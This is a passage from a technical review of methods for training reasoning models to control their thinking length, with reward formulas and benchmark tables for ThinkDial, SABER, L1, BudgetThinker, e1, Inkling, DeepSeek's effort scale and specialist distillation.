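| AIME 2025, low | 80 | 57.1 | 39% | 29% |
| AIME 2024, medium | 70 | 68.3 | 87% | 47% |
| AIME 2025, medium | 70 | 70.2 | 90% | 50% |

The medium-mode claim roughly holds on AIME, but the low-mode claim does not. If low mode really saved three quarters of the tokens, it lost about half of the reference accuracy on AIME 2024 and three fifths on AIME 2025. These losses are larger than claimed even if "15%" means percentage points. A fall from 60% to 45%, for example, would keep 75% of the accuracy and give a score of 75.

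The team published the underlying accuracies and token counts only as graphs, but the axes allow a rough check. The accuracy labels run from 50% to 90% for AIME 2024 and from 40% to 90% for AIME 2025. If the plotted results stay within those labels, low mode kept at least 60% of the reference accuracy on AIME 2024 and at least 48% on AIME 2025. Combined with the composite scores, this implies that it saved at most about two thirds of the tokens on each. These limits are approximate because points can lie slightly beyond the outermost labels, but they suggest that low mode fell short of its token target on AIME and may also have missed its accuracy limit.

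On GSM8K, low mode scores 99.3 and medium mode 98.7, far above what the claims imply. The lowest accuracy label on that graph is 94%. If the reference model scored at least that, no mode could keep more than about 106% of its accuracy, so low mode must have saved at least 92% of the tokens and medium mode at least 91%, though medium mode was supposed to save half. The two modes behave almost the same on easy problems, which fits the calculation above, where a group of correct rollouts puts equal pressure on both.

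An average over all the tests would hide this pattern. Low mode's mean score is 73.3, short of 80, and it depends heavily on GSM8K, where the model had little need for long reasoning. On AIME-level problems, low mode will probably save less or lose more accuracy than the headline claim suggests.

### Removing parts of the recipe

He et al. also tested versions of ThinkDial without some of its parts. Each cell gives the composite scores for low, medium and high mode, in that order. The AIME scores come from 32 attempts at each problem.

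| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 63.4, 68.3, 108.4 | 57.1, 70.2, 107.6 | 99.3, 98.7, 100.8 |
| No mode-labeled SFT | 59.5, 68.1, 84.7 | 57.7, 62.8, 85.7 | 93.9, 94.6, 99.0 |
| No accuracy-only phase | 48.6, 64.6, 95.5 | 47.1, 61.7, 87.2 | 98.4, 95.6, 100.5 |
| Traces cut from outside | 47.1, 40.5, 106.5 | 44.3, 38.2, 108.8 | 76.6, 82.9, 100.1 |

The model trained without mode-labeled SFT still had SFT on ordinary reasoning traces, but it first saw the modes during reinforcement learning. High mode dropped the most, from 108.4 to 84.7 on AIME 2024, while low mode changed little. He and colleagues attribute this to interference between modes. At the start of the second phase, the model responds similarly to all three prompts, so rewarding brevity in low and medium mode also shortens its reasoning in high mode. This suggests that the labeled examples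 help mainly by preserving long reasoning, rather than by teaching short reasoning.

Removing the accuracy-only phase lowered AIME scores in both high and low mode. High mode lost 12.9 points on AIME 2024 and 20.4 on AIME 2025, while low mode lost 14.8 and 10.0. Low mode's scores fell below 50, the score for ignoring the mode. If this version trained for only the remaining 40 steps, it had less than a third of the full recipe's reinforcement learning, which may explain part of the loss. Wang and colleagues give some independent support for building up reasoning first. In their SFT experiments with 20,000 examples, models that learned to reason before they learned the two modes averaged 870 tokens on MATH500 with thinking off, compared with 2,214 for models that learned both at once.

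Cutting off reasoning traces from outside the model produced the lowest AIME scores in low and medium mode, but it scored 106.5 and 108.8 in high mode, where no cutting is needed. The full recipe scored about the same in high mode, at 108.4 and 107.6. These scores show that ThinkDial's high mode did not get worse, but they are not evidence that learning several modes makes a model better at its highest setting.

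The complete recipe did much better than SFT alone in high mode and on GSM8K. But in low mode, SFT alone scored higher on both AIME tests, with 66.0 and 63.8. Reinforcement learning therefore restored accuracy in high mode but did not improve the trade-off between accuracy and thinking length in low mode on hard problems.

### Four modes without labeled examples

In *SABER*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning alone to train two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and its 7B version, to follow four modes. Both models had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, but neither had been trained on examples labeled by mode. The work challenges the idea that modes need their own SFT stage.

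The modes are called NoThink, FastThink, CoreThink and DeepThink. FastThink asks for reasoning strictly under 128 tokens and CoreThink for under 4,096. DeepThink sets no limit, and NoThink asks for an answer without reasoning. To assign training problems to modes, the team first ran the original model on each one and counted its thinking tokens:

- If the model solved a problem with up to 4,096 thinking tokens, the new budget was 128.
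- If it needed between 4,096 and 16,384, the new budget was 4,096.
- If it needed more than 16,384, there was no limit.
- If it failed, as it did on about 40% of the problems, the team either kept the budget matching its original length or removed the limit, with half of these problems in each group.

Most budgets were therefore one level below what the model had used, which forced it to shorten its reasoning from the start. The team used only 2,000 problems, half mathematics and half programming, and added a NoThink copy of each.

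A correct answer earned 1. The model lost 1 for a badly formatted response, 0.4 for exceeding the budget, and another 0.4 if its thinking tokens fell outside a range of 0.2 to 1.2 times the original count. The lower limit was meant to stop the model from earning reward by keeping its thinking extremely short.

For many problems, though, the two length rules conflict. Suppose the original model used 3,000 thinking tokens, so the budget is 128 and the permitted range is 600 to 3,600. A correct response then gets these rewards:

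| Thinking tokens | Over budget | Outside the range | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 128 | No | Yes | 0.6 |
| 129 to 599 | Yes | Yes | 0.2 |
| 600 to 3,600 | Yes | No | 0.6 |
| Over 3,600 | Yes | Yes | 0.2 |

The model gains nothing by shortening its thinking from 3,000 tokens to 600, or even to 128. The conflict arises whenever the original model used between 640 and 4,096 tokens. This probably helps explain why FastThink traces were so much longer than requested. The smaller model averaged 2,899 thinking tokens on MATH500, an adherence error of about +21.6. Each cell in the results below gives accuracy, then mean thinking tokens.

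| Mode | MATH500, 1.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | MATH500, 7B | GSM8K, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9%, 8,042 | 82.1%, 3,471 | 91.5%, 8,221 | 91.4%, 3,402 |
| DeepThink | 83.2%, 5,353 | 85.7%, 1,947 | 91.9%, 6,265 | 92.0%, 2,351 |
| CoreThink | 82.1%, 3,294 | 83.1%, 930 | 90.1%, 2,820 | 91.7%, 1,319 |
| FastThink | 81.4%, 2,899 | 82.5%, 778 | 86.5%, 1,563 | 90.3%, 495 |
| NoThink | 76.3%, 0 | 78.1%, 0 | 85.1%, 0 | 89.2%, 0 |
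| Original, thinking off | 65.1%, 0 | 61.1%, 0 | 79.1%, 0 | 86.4%, 0 |

The modes came out in the right order, and DeepThink was more accurate than the original model at both sizes. For the smaller model, even FastThink beat the original, with 64% fewer thinking tokens. For the larger model, FastThink scored 5 percentage points lower than the original on MATH500. Mode switching also carried over to logic puzzles, which were not in the training data. On these puzzles, the 7B model scored 38.3% in DeepThink and 30.6% in FastThink, compared with 36.4% before training.

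Zhao and colleagues illustrate the modes by asking how many divisors 196 has. All three thinking modes factor it as 2² × 7² and calculate (2 + 1) × (2 + 1) = 9. DeepThink then lists the nine divisors as a check. FastThink skips the check but completes the solution, whereas ThinkDial's low-mode training examples often stop partway through a solution.

These results show that labeled SFT is not always necessary, but they do not contradict ThinkDial's finding about hard problems, because SABER's tests did not include AIME. Without labeled SFT, ThinkDial had large losses only on AIME, and in high mode it kept 99.0% of the reference accuracy on GSM8K. He and colleagues also compared their model with one already trained for accuracy with reinforcement learning, while Zhao and colleagues used a baseline without that training. Reinforcement learning can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to modes,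 and Zhao and colleagues credit part of their gain to less repetition in the traces. In the smaller model, the supposedly unlimited DeepThink mode also used 33% fewer tokens on MATH500 than the original.

SABER's results may also look better than they should if reasoning moves from the thinking section into the answer. Its length rules and published averages count only thinking tokens, and its reward ignores answer length. In the smaller model, NoThink gained 11.2 percentage points on MATH500 with zero thinking tokens, but some of that gain may come from longer answers.

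When the team trained the 1.5B model with budgets that matched the original lengths, rather than budgets set one level lower, FastThink's average on MATH500 rose from 2,899 tokens to 4,896, and the three thinking modes used nearly the same number of tokens. Accuracy barely changed. Removing the NoThink examples lowered NoThink accuracy from 76.3% to 61.4%, below that of the original model with thinking off.

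### A small share of prompts in a large model

NVIDIA combined labeled SFT with reinforcement learning in a much larger model. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, about 2.5% of the prompts in the main reinforcement-learning stage used medium-effort mode. NVIDIA adjusted rewards for length only on these prompts, which covered mathematics, science and programming. Each training batch held 8,192 rollouts, 16 for each of 512 prompts, so about 13 prompts per batch used medium-effort mode.

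Averaged over the ten tasks of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, medium effort used about 40% as many tokens as the regular mode, and accuracy dropped by roughly 7%. Medium effort also saved tokens on kinds of task that its prompts had not covered. If the accuracy drop is relative to the regular mode, medium effort would score about 76 on ThinkDial's composite metric, higher than ThinkDial's own medium mode scores on AIME. But the index mixes many kinds of task, and ThinkDial's scores depend heavily on difficulty.

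The small share of prompts may help protect the regular mode, since nearly all of the training rewards accuracy regardless of mode. NVIDIA could also calibrate the shorter-thinking mode by adjusting the settings of the length reward, but it has not published the formula. It has not tested the model with either stage removed, so its results don't show how much the labeled examples and the length reward each contributed.

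NVIDIA used the same recipe for a later model, with about 4% of prompts in medium-effort mode. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports 2.2 times fewer tokens and an accuracy drop of about 9% on the same index. The larger share of medium-effort prompts did not come with a larger reduction in tokens, but the two models differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

The same paper does give an exact length reward for a separate video model that NVIDIA used as a teacher. A correct response keeps its full reward up to 1,024 thinking tokens. The reward then falls linearly to 95% at 4,096 tokens and stays there. Unlike ThinkDial's formula, this one gives no extra reward for shortening a trace that is already under 1,024 tokens, and it does not adjust the reward for wrong answers based on length.

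## Training on token counts and effort numbers

A named mode indicates that the model should think less without specifying how much less. ThinkDial's length reward, for example, only compares rollouts with one another, so the model has no target length. A token count in the prompt provides a target, so the reward can measure how far each response missed it. An effort number is on a scale but doesn't specify a target in tokens, so developers have to tie its values to response length another way.

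### Rewarding a requested length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, taught a small reasoning model to follow token counts with reinforcement learning alone, without labeled SFT examples. They added a sentence such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each mathematics problem, with the number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. Each response then received this reward:

reward = correctness − α × |tokens requested − tokens used|

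Correctness is scored 1 or 0, and the penalty per token, α, is 0.0003, so missing the target length by 1,000 tokens in either direction lowers the reward by 0.3. The count covers the whole response, so moving reasoning from the trace into the answer doesn't change the penalty. The resulting model is L1-Exact.

Many users care only about staying under a limit. For them, Aggarwal and Welleck trained L1-Exact further with a different reward:

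reward = correctness × clip(α × (tokens requested − tokens used) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. During the training that produced L1-Max, some prompts still asked for an exact length and kept the original reward, while the others stated a maximum. On their project page, Aggarwal and Welleck give the two wordings as "Think for exactly 512 tokens" and "Think for maximum 1024 tokens".

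The table gives both rewards for a request of 2,000 tokens, assuming the same α.

| Tokens used | Exact, correct | Exact, wrong | Maximum, correct | Maximum, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The exact reward encourages the model to use up its budget, even when it could have solved the problem in 500 tokens. The maximum reward encourages it to finish early and falls gradually above the limit, so a correct response that runs slightly over still scores higher than a wrong one. Wrong answers score 0 at every length, so training on unsolved problems does not push the model to give up sooner, which can happen under ThinkDial's formula.

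Aggarwal and Welleck started with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that its developers had already trained with reinforcement learning in a context window of 24,000 tokens. They trained it further with GRPO on the same set of about 40,000 mathematics problems the developers had used, for 700 steps on exact lengths and another 120 for L1-Max. Because their computing power was limited, they restricted the context to 4,000 tokens in training and 8,000 in tests.

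Other developers have applied the method to longer traces. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that the South Korean company Naver trained with the same two rewards, using the exact-length reward for about 300 steps and the maximum-length reward for 100. The developers used only five budgets in the prompts, doubling from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, because they expected a short list to speed up learning.

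### How closely L1 follows its budget

Aggarwal and Welleck tested L1-Exact with requests for 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. On mathematics, its average length was within about 3% of the request. In Verma's experiment, Qwen3-8B, without training to follow token counts, had length errors ranging from 28% too short to 69% too long.

The 3% figure flatters the model somewhat, because responses that are too long and too short cancel out in an average. The root-mean-square error, in which they cannot cancel, was 18%. On a request of 2,048 tokens, that is a typical miss of nearly 400. Another 500 training steps reduced most of the errors:

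| Type of test | Mean error | Root-mean-square error | Mean error after more training | Root-mean-square error after more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% | 31.4% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 23.6% | 33.5% |

All the training problems were mathematical, so the other two rows show how far the skill carries over. The model did worst on knowledge questions with large budgets, probably because it had little to reason about. The extra training also slightly lowered accuracy at large budgets. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest this is because a model that keeps strictly to its budget can no longer run over on a hard problem.

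### What L1 gains over cutting and what it loses

Aggarwal and Welleck compared L1 with its starting model under s1's budget forcing, which cuts traces short or prolongs them with "Wait". With 512 or 1,024 tokens, L1 was at least twice as accurate as the budget-forced model, scoring 20 to 25 percentage points higher. The advantage shrinks as the budget grows, because more traces finish before the cutoff.

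An example in the L1 paper shows how checking can be lost under a small budget. The task is to find the largest possible real part of (75 + 117i)z + (96 + 144i)/z, where z is a complex number of absolute value 4. The answer is √(324² + 432²) = √291,600 = 540. Asked for 512 tokens, L1-Exact set up the problem and reached the right square root, but added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600 and answered 625.6. Asked for 3,600 tokens, it added correctly, checked the root and answered 540. The short response included every step of the argument but no check that could have caught the addition error. This fits a word count across many responses, where terms for checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent at 4,096 tokens as at 512.

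The comparison with the starting model, which has no length control, is less favorable. Aggarwal and Welleck also trained that model further under the 4,000-token limit without length instructions, to separate the effect of the limit from the effect of the instructions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.2% | 27.3% |
| Starting model, trained further under the 4,000-token limit | 32.1% | 25.4% |
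| L1-Exact | 24.8% | 22.5% |
| L1-Max | 27.3% | 21.5% |
| L1-Exact, asked for 1,024 tokens | 10.2% | 12.3% |
| L1-Max, asked for 1,024 tokens | 16.3% | 11.9% |

Averaged over four mathematics tests, L1-Exact scored about 1% below the model trained under the same limit but without length instructions, and L1-Max matched that model. On AIME the gap was 3 to 7 points. Compared with the starting model, L1-Exact lost 15.4 points on AIME 2024, and the model without length instructions lost about half as much. The AIME 2025 results are more trustworthy because that exam came out after all these models were trained. L1-Exact lost 4.8 points on it, and L1-Max lost 5.8.

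L1-Max is more accurate at short lengths than its size suggests. It averaged 47.8% on the four tests with about 816 tokens per response, while GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model without a separate reasoning stage, scored 45.6% with 840. Learning to reason at length therefore seems to help a model even when its responses must be short, provided it has also been trained to keep them short.

### Telling the model how much budget is left

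L1 is given its budget once, before it begins, and then has to keep track of how much it has written. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model needs reminders along the way. Its software inserts a special token after each eighth of the budget to mark how much remains, so a 4,000-token budget has a marker every 500 tokens.

Because the markers stand for fractions of the budget, the same small set works for a budget of any size. Numbered markers placed every 50 tokens would require 200 different markers for a budget of 10,000 tokens. On MATH500, the fractional markers gave higher accuracy than fixed-interval markers or no markers. Markers every 250 tokens also did better than markers every 50, which suggests that frequent interruptions hurt the reasoning.

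Wen and colleagues used SFT on 41,000 problems with solutions to teach the model what the markers mean. They set each example's budget by rounding its solution's length up to the next multiple of 50, much as CRE-SFT rounds up to a power of two. They mixed long reasoning traces with short solutions so that the training data covered a wide range of budgets.

Reinforcement learning on 14,000 mathematics problems followed, with this reward:

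reward = 0.7 × correctness + 0.15 × format + 0.15 × length score

length score = max(0, 1 − γ × ((budget − tokens used) / budget)²)

The factor γ is 1 for a response within the budget and 16 for one that exceeds it. A response that leaves half its budget unused has a length score of 0.75, while one that runs over by 10% scores 0.84 and one that runs over by 25% scores 0. A correct response gets a total reward of at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.3, so the length score can never give a wrong answer a higher reward than a correct one.

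Wen and colleagues expected short, complete solutions to be harder to learn than long ones, so they trained with a budget of 6,000 tokens, then 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000, and finished with a random mixture of the four. The table shows results on MATH500 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version at each stage. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of responses that ended within the budget without a forced stop.

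| Training so far | Budget 2,000 | Budget 4,000 | Budget 6,000 | Budget 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 79.6%, 47.0% | 85.2%, 67.8% | 86.0%, 76.2% | 84.6%, 85.6% |
| Then 4,000 | 80.0%, 62.8% | 86.0%, 78.6% | 84.6%, 85.8% | 86.4%, 93.8% |
| Then 3,000 | 80.0%, 66.4% | 84.2%, 84.6% | 85.0%, 89.8% | 87.2%, 95.4% |
| Then 2,000 | 83.6%, 86.8% | 84.6%, 95.4% | 84.6%, 97.2% | 85.2%, 98.6% |
| Then all four mixed | 81.6%, 79.8% | 84.8%, 95.4% | 85.8%, 95.0% | 87.4%, 97.2% |

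The training clearly improved adherence. The share of responses that finished within a 2,000-token budget rose from 47.0% to 86.8%, then fell to 79.8% after the mixed stage. Accuracy changed much less, and with one attempt at each of 500 problems, differences of one or two points could be chance. Software forced an answer from every unfinished response, which explains why accuracy at 2,000 tokens was already near 80% when fewer than half the responses finished.

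Training on each tighter budget also made the model finish in time more often at the larger budgets. So the model had partly learned to write less regardless of the budget, as Zavidnyi and colleagues found for training under a single fixed limit. The mixed stage was meant to undo this, and accuracy at 10,000 tokens recovered from 85.2% to 87.4%.

On MATH500 and AMC 2023, BudgetThinker was on average 4.2% more accurate than the original model and 5.7% more accurate than *ThinkPrune*, a method that repeats reinforcement learning under increasingly tight token limits. On AIME 2024 the three were nearly equal. BudgetThinker scored 16.3% with 2,000 tokens and 28.9% with 10,000, compared with 14.8% and 28.9% for the original model. Knowing how much budget is left does not help much if the model cannot find a short solution. Running the model with this method also requires modified software to insert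 the markers.

### Asking for a share of the usual length

A token count is useful only if the user knows roughly how many tokens the problem needs. For QwQ, a budget of 2,000 tokens would be more than enough for a typical GSM8K problem but only about a quarter of the usual length on AIME 2024. L1-Max and BudgetThinker can stop early on an easy problem, but the user still has to set a limit high enough for a hard one.

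Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *e1*, raise this objection and ask for a relative amount of effort instead. Their prompt ends with a sentence such as "Let's spend 50% effort." The model tries to satisfy this objective, where r is the requested effort as a fraction:

maximize correctness, subject to tokens used / T < r

T = 2.5 × average length of the correct rollouts for the same problem and effort

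During training, a correct response that meets the condition scores 1 and every other response scores 0. Kleinman and colleagues varied r between 0.2 and 1.

Suppose three of the 16 rollouts for a problem are correct, at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. Their average is 2,000, so T is 5,000. At 100% effort the limit is 5,000 tokens and all three score 1. At 50% the limit is 2,500, so the longest scores 0. At 40% only the shortest scores 1, and at 20% none of them does. On a harder problem with correct solutions ten times as long, the limits would also be ten times as high, so the user can choose an effort level without knowing how hard the problem is.

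Training recalculates the average length from the model's latest rollouts instead of fixing it at the original model's length, so the limits tighten as responses get shorter. Below 40% effort, the limit is always lower than the current average, so training keeps pushing the model to shorten its responses. Even at 100%, a response more than 2.5 times as long as the average gets no reward. Response length fell throughout training, while accuracy rose at effort levels of 70% and above.

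The effort number corresponds only loosely to response length. In one problem, seven bags hold equal numbers of coins, and an eighth bag of 53 coins is added. The coins, now more than 200 in all, can be redistributed equally among the eight bags, and the task is to find the smallest number there could have been before the eighth bag was added. The model correctly answered 203 at both 100% and 50% effort, but it used 1,183 tokens at 100% and 224 at 50%, which is 19% as many. Kleinman and colleagues therefore provide a table, built from 45 sample problems, that converts a desired share of tokens into an effort value. With the table, the average error was 11%.

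They trained Qwen models of four sizes that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. Training used the same problems as L1, with responses of up to 15,000 tokens. The table shows how many times fewer tokens each model needed after training to match its original accuracy.

| Parameters | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 7 billion | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
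| 14 billion | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 32 billion | Not matched | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The saving is roughly threefold for the two smaller models and twofold for the larger ones. The largest never regained its original MATH500 accuracy. At full effort, it scored 3 points lower while using 3.7 times fewer tokens. These models had learned to reason by imitation, with no earlier reinforcement learning of their own, so they probably had more unnecessary reasoning to cut than a model like the one L1 started from.

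Kleinman and colleagues also trained a version from that same starting model, with responses of up to 4,000 tokens, to compare it with L1. It beat s1's method at every effort level, and above 60% effort it beat L1-Exact and slightly outperformed L1-Max. At full effort, it used only about 20% of its tokens on the easier half of the problems. Effort control also worked outside mathematics, where higher effort generally produced longer and more accurate responses. But on GPQA Diamond and a broad knowledge test, e1 was less accurate than the original model.

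### A price per token

A simpler way to train a relative setting is to penalize every token and lower the penalty when more effort is requested. Kleinman and colleagues tried this with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The prompt included the problem's point value, from 1 to 5, and the penalty per token was λ divided by that value. With λ at 0.0001, responses became shorter, but the point value didn't affect their length. Raising λ to 0.001 made the point value affect length, but the model used fewer than 2,000 tokens on every test and accuracy fell sharply.

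This is probably partly because ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When every rollout is correct, that division cancels out differences in how heavily length is penalized, as it does with ThinkDial's low and medium modes. A target length avoids this because changing the target changes which response scores best, not just by how much.

Developers have nevertheless made per-token penalties work in large models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes a model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token. The company varied the effort number in the system message from sample to sample and adjusted the per-token penalty with it. After a brief SFT stage on synthetic data from models including Kimi K2.5, reinforcement learning took up most of the post-training compute and ran to more than 30 million rollouts.

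Raschka infers that the reward probably had this form, where e is the effort value:

reward = correctness − λ(e) × tokens used

The penalty λ(e) would decrease as effort increases. Thinking Machines has not published the formula or the penalty values, or said whether the SFT examples also included effort values.

The per-token penalty changed the style of Inkling's traces as well as their length. During training, the traces gradually dropped grammatical words but remained comprehensible, although the reward did not explicitly target this. The penalty applies to every word, including those the argument doesn't need. Fan and colleagues found that training on telegraphic traces lowered accuracy, but a deletion tool had shortened those traces. Inkling, by contrast, developed its own shorthand during training that also rewarded correct answers.

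### DeepSeek's published reward

DeepSeek has published the form of the reward behind the 1-to-100 effort scale of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which it put into service in September 2026. It applied the method to single questions and to agent tasks that take many turns. The usual reward for a response changes by this amount:

length reward = −min{C, k(b) × ℓ / L}

Here b is the effort value, ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens and L is a reference length. C caps the length penalty, so if C is below 1, a correct response always scores above 0. Unlike L1's reward, this one counts only reasoning tokens, so it does not itself discourage the model from continuing its reasoning in the answer.

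The price falls exponentially as the effort value rises:

k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

The lowest effort value used in training is b_min, and k₀ is the penalty at that value. Each time the effort rises by τ, the penalty is divided by about 2.72. DeepSeek sets τ to the average gap between the trained effort values, multiplied by an adjustable factor.

DeepSeek's description of the reward does not give these constants, so the following numbers are illustrative. They assume the lowest trained value is 25. The last column also assumes an initial k₀ of 0.3, a reference length of 10,000 tokens and a response that stays below the cap.

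| Effort value | k as a share of k₀, τ = 25 | k as a share of k₀, τ = 50 | Deduction for 10,000 tokens, τ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.300 |
| 50 | 0.368 | 0.607 | 0.110 |
| 75 | 0.135 | 0.368 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.223 | 0.015 |

The penalty per token is 20 times as large at effort 25 as at effort 100 with the faster decay, and 4.5 times as large with the slower one. With the slower decay, the model would probably behave more similarly across effort levels.

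### Why DeepSeek compares responses only within one effort level

For each problem, DeepSeek samples several responses at each of several effort values. It then subtracts the average reward at each effort value from the rewards of the responses at that value, instead of using one average for the whole problem.

Using the illustrative prices, suppose that four responses to a problem are all correct. The two at effort 25 use 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, and the two at effort 100 use 10,000 and 20,000.

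| Response | Reward | Advantage, all four together | Advantage within its effort level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort 25, 5,000 tokens | 0.850 | −0.026 | +0.075 |
| Effort 25, 10,000 tokens | 0.700 | −0.176 | −0.075 |
| Effort 100, 10,000 tokens | 0.985 | +0.109 | +0.007 |
| Effort 100, 20,000 tokens | 0.970 | +0.094 | −0.007 |

If training compared all four responses, it would discourage the 5,000-token response, which is the kind low effort should produce, only because its tokens are penalized more heavily. Compared only with responses at its own effort level, it gets a clear positive advantage. At effort 100, the preference for the shorter response is weak, so training does little to shorten the model's reasoning there.

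This preference is weak only if training doesn't divide by the standard deviation. DeepSeek describes only subtracting the average, but also mentions that "subgroup reward normalization" can change the strength of training. If DeepSeek did divide, training would favor brevity equally strongly at every effort level on problems the model always solves, and the model would learn to tell the levels apart only from problems with a mix of right and wrong answers.

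### The argument for an exponential price

In an appendix, DeepSeek explains the exponential formula with a simplified model of a single problem. Let p(ℓ) be the probability of solving the problem after ℓ reasoning tokens. More thinking is worthwhile as long as the next token adds more to this probability than it costs. The best length is therefore the one at which the two are equal:

p′(ℓ) = k(b) / L

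The derivative p′(ℓ) is the gain from one more token. DeepSeek assumes that this gain shrinks exponentially as the trace gets longer:

p′(ℓ) ≈ a × exp(−ℓ / s)

The constant a is the initial gain, and s says how slowly the returns diminish. Solving for the best length gives

best length ≈ s × log(a × L / k₀) + (s / τ) × (b − b_min)

The effort value b appears only in the last term, so each extra point of effort adds the same number of tokens, s/τ. The relationship is linear because the penalty per token falls exponentially as effort rises, and the gain from each extra token falls exponentially as the response gets longer.

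For example, suppose the prices are the same as before, with τ = 25, and a problem has a = 0.0002 and s = 4,000. The model never solves this problem without thinking, and solves it at most 80% of the time with thinking.

| Effort value | Best length in tokens | Probability of solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7,600 | 68.0% |
| 50 | 11,600 | 75.6% |
| 75 | 15,600 | 78.4% |
| 100 | 19,600 | 79.4% |

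Each step adds 4,000 tokens, but the accuracy gain drops from 7.6 points to 2.8 and then 1.0. If the length penalty instead fell in equal steps from its highest to its lowest value, the three steps would add about 1,500, 2,500 and 8,000 tokens, so most of the increase in length would come from the last step.

The size of a step also depends on the problem. Where returns diminish slowly, s is large and each point of effort adds more tokens. DeepSeek's measurements are consistent with this. Between effort 25 and effort 100, the average response grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens on AIME 2026 and from 29,100 to 86,100 on MathArena Apex 2025, a much harder set of competition problems. A single effort value can thus suit both easy and hard problems, whereas Kleinman and colleagues found that a single token count does not. But users have to measure how many tokens a setting uses on their own tasks.

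DeepSeek presents the derivation as a local approximation and does not claim that measured lengths must follow a straight line. The effort instruction may change how the model approaches a problem as well as when it stops, and agent tasks vary in their number of turns. The argument also no longer holds once a response reaches the cap, because further tokens then add no penalty. A low effort value may therefore stop limiting length on problems that need very long traces, where responses use the most compute.

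### Effort values the model never saw in training

DeepSeek trained on only some of the values on its effort scale. It reports that untrained values in between, such as 60, produce intermediate amounts of reasoning. The length penalties exist only during training, so no software looks up a penalty or a length when a user enters one of these values.

This probably works because the model has learned the order of numbers from ordinary text, so it already treats 60 as a number between 50 and 75. If training has linked 50 with shorter traces and 75 with longer ones, the simplest pattern that fits both also covers the values between them. Thinking Machines relies on similar behavior for Inkling's continuous scale and advises developers in its documentation to try several values on their own task.

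Values outside the trained range are riskier because the model has trained examples on only one side of them. BudgetThinker's reinforcement learning used no budget above 6,000 tokens, yet 97.2% of its MATH500 responses finished within a 10,000-token budget. This was an easy test, because a model can meet a generous limit by writing as much as it did under a tighter one. A request for less thinking than the model had practiced would be harder to follow, because the model would have to find a shorter solution than any that training had rewarded.

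## Training one specialist per mode and merging them

ThinkDial, L1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each train one model on all of its modes or budgets together. Rewarding brevity in one mode can also shorten responses in the others, as happened in one version of ThinkDial. Some developers avoid this by training a separate model, or specialist, for each mode. They then use on-policy distillation to teach a single student model to behave like the specialist for the mode specified in the prompt.

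### How one student learns from several teachers

Liang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, a project from Peking University and the Chinese company Tencent, repeat these steps:

1. They choose a problem and one of the modes at random, and put that mode's system prompt before the problem.
2. The student writes a complete response.
3. The specialist for that mode processes the same prompt and the student's response. It writes nothing itself, but computes a probability for each of the student's tokens, given the tokens before it.
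4. Training makes a token more probable if the specialist gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less probable if the specialist gave it a lower one.

The score of each token is

score = log(specialist's probability / student's probability)

Suppose the student has just reached an answer, and it can either write "Wait" and check its work or write the end-of-thinking marker. With made-up probabilities, the two specialists would score these tokens as follows:

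| Next token | Student | Low specialist | Score in low mode | High specialist | Score in high mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 60% | 5% | −2.48 | 70% | +0.15 |
| End marker | 40% | 95% | +0.87 | 30% | −0.29 |

In low mode, the student learns to stop here, while in high mode it learns to continue slightly more often than it already does. It picks up each specialist's typical length from many small choices like this one. Nothing in this step measures length or checks the answer. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a model that combines seven specialists in different subjects, describes turning off the answer checks during distillation so that only the teachers' probabilities affect the student.

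Reinforcement learning gives a 10,000-token response a single reward, while distillation gives a score for each token. Developers could also use SFT to train the student on the specialists' responses, but the student would then get no correction for the mistakes it makes in its own.

Scoring only the token that the student wrote takes little compute, but the result is noisy. In the low-mode example, the score is −2.48 if the student writes "Wait" and +0.87 if it stops, and the average over many attempts is −1.14. The alternative is to compute this average exactly at every position, over every token in the vocabulary. With its sign reversed, the average is the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes a compromise that includes only the k tokens to which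 the student assigns the highest probability.

### DeepSeek V4's three modes

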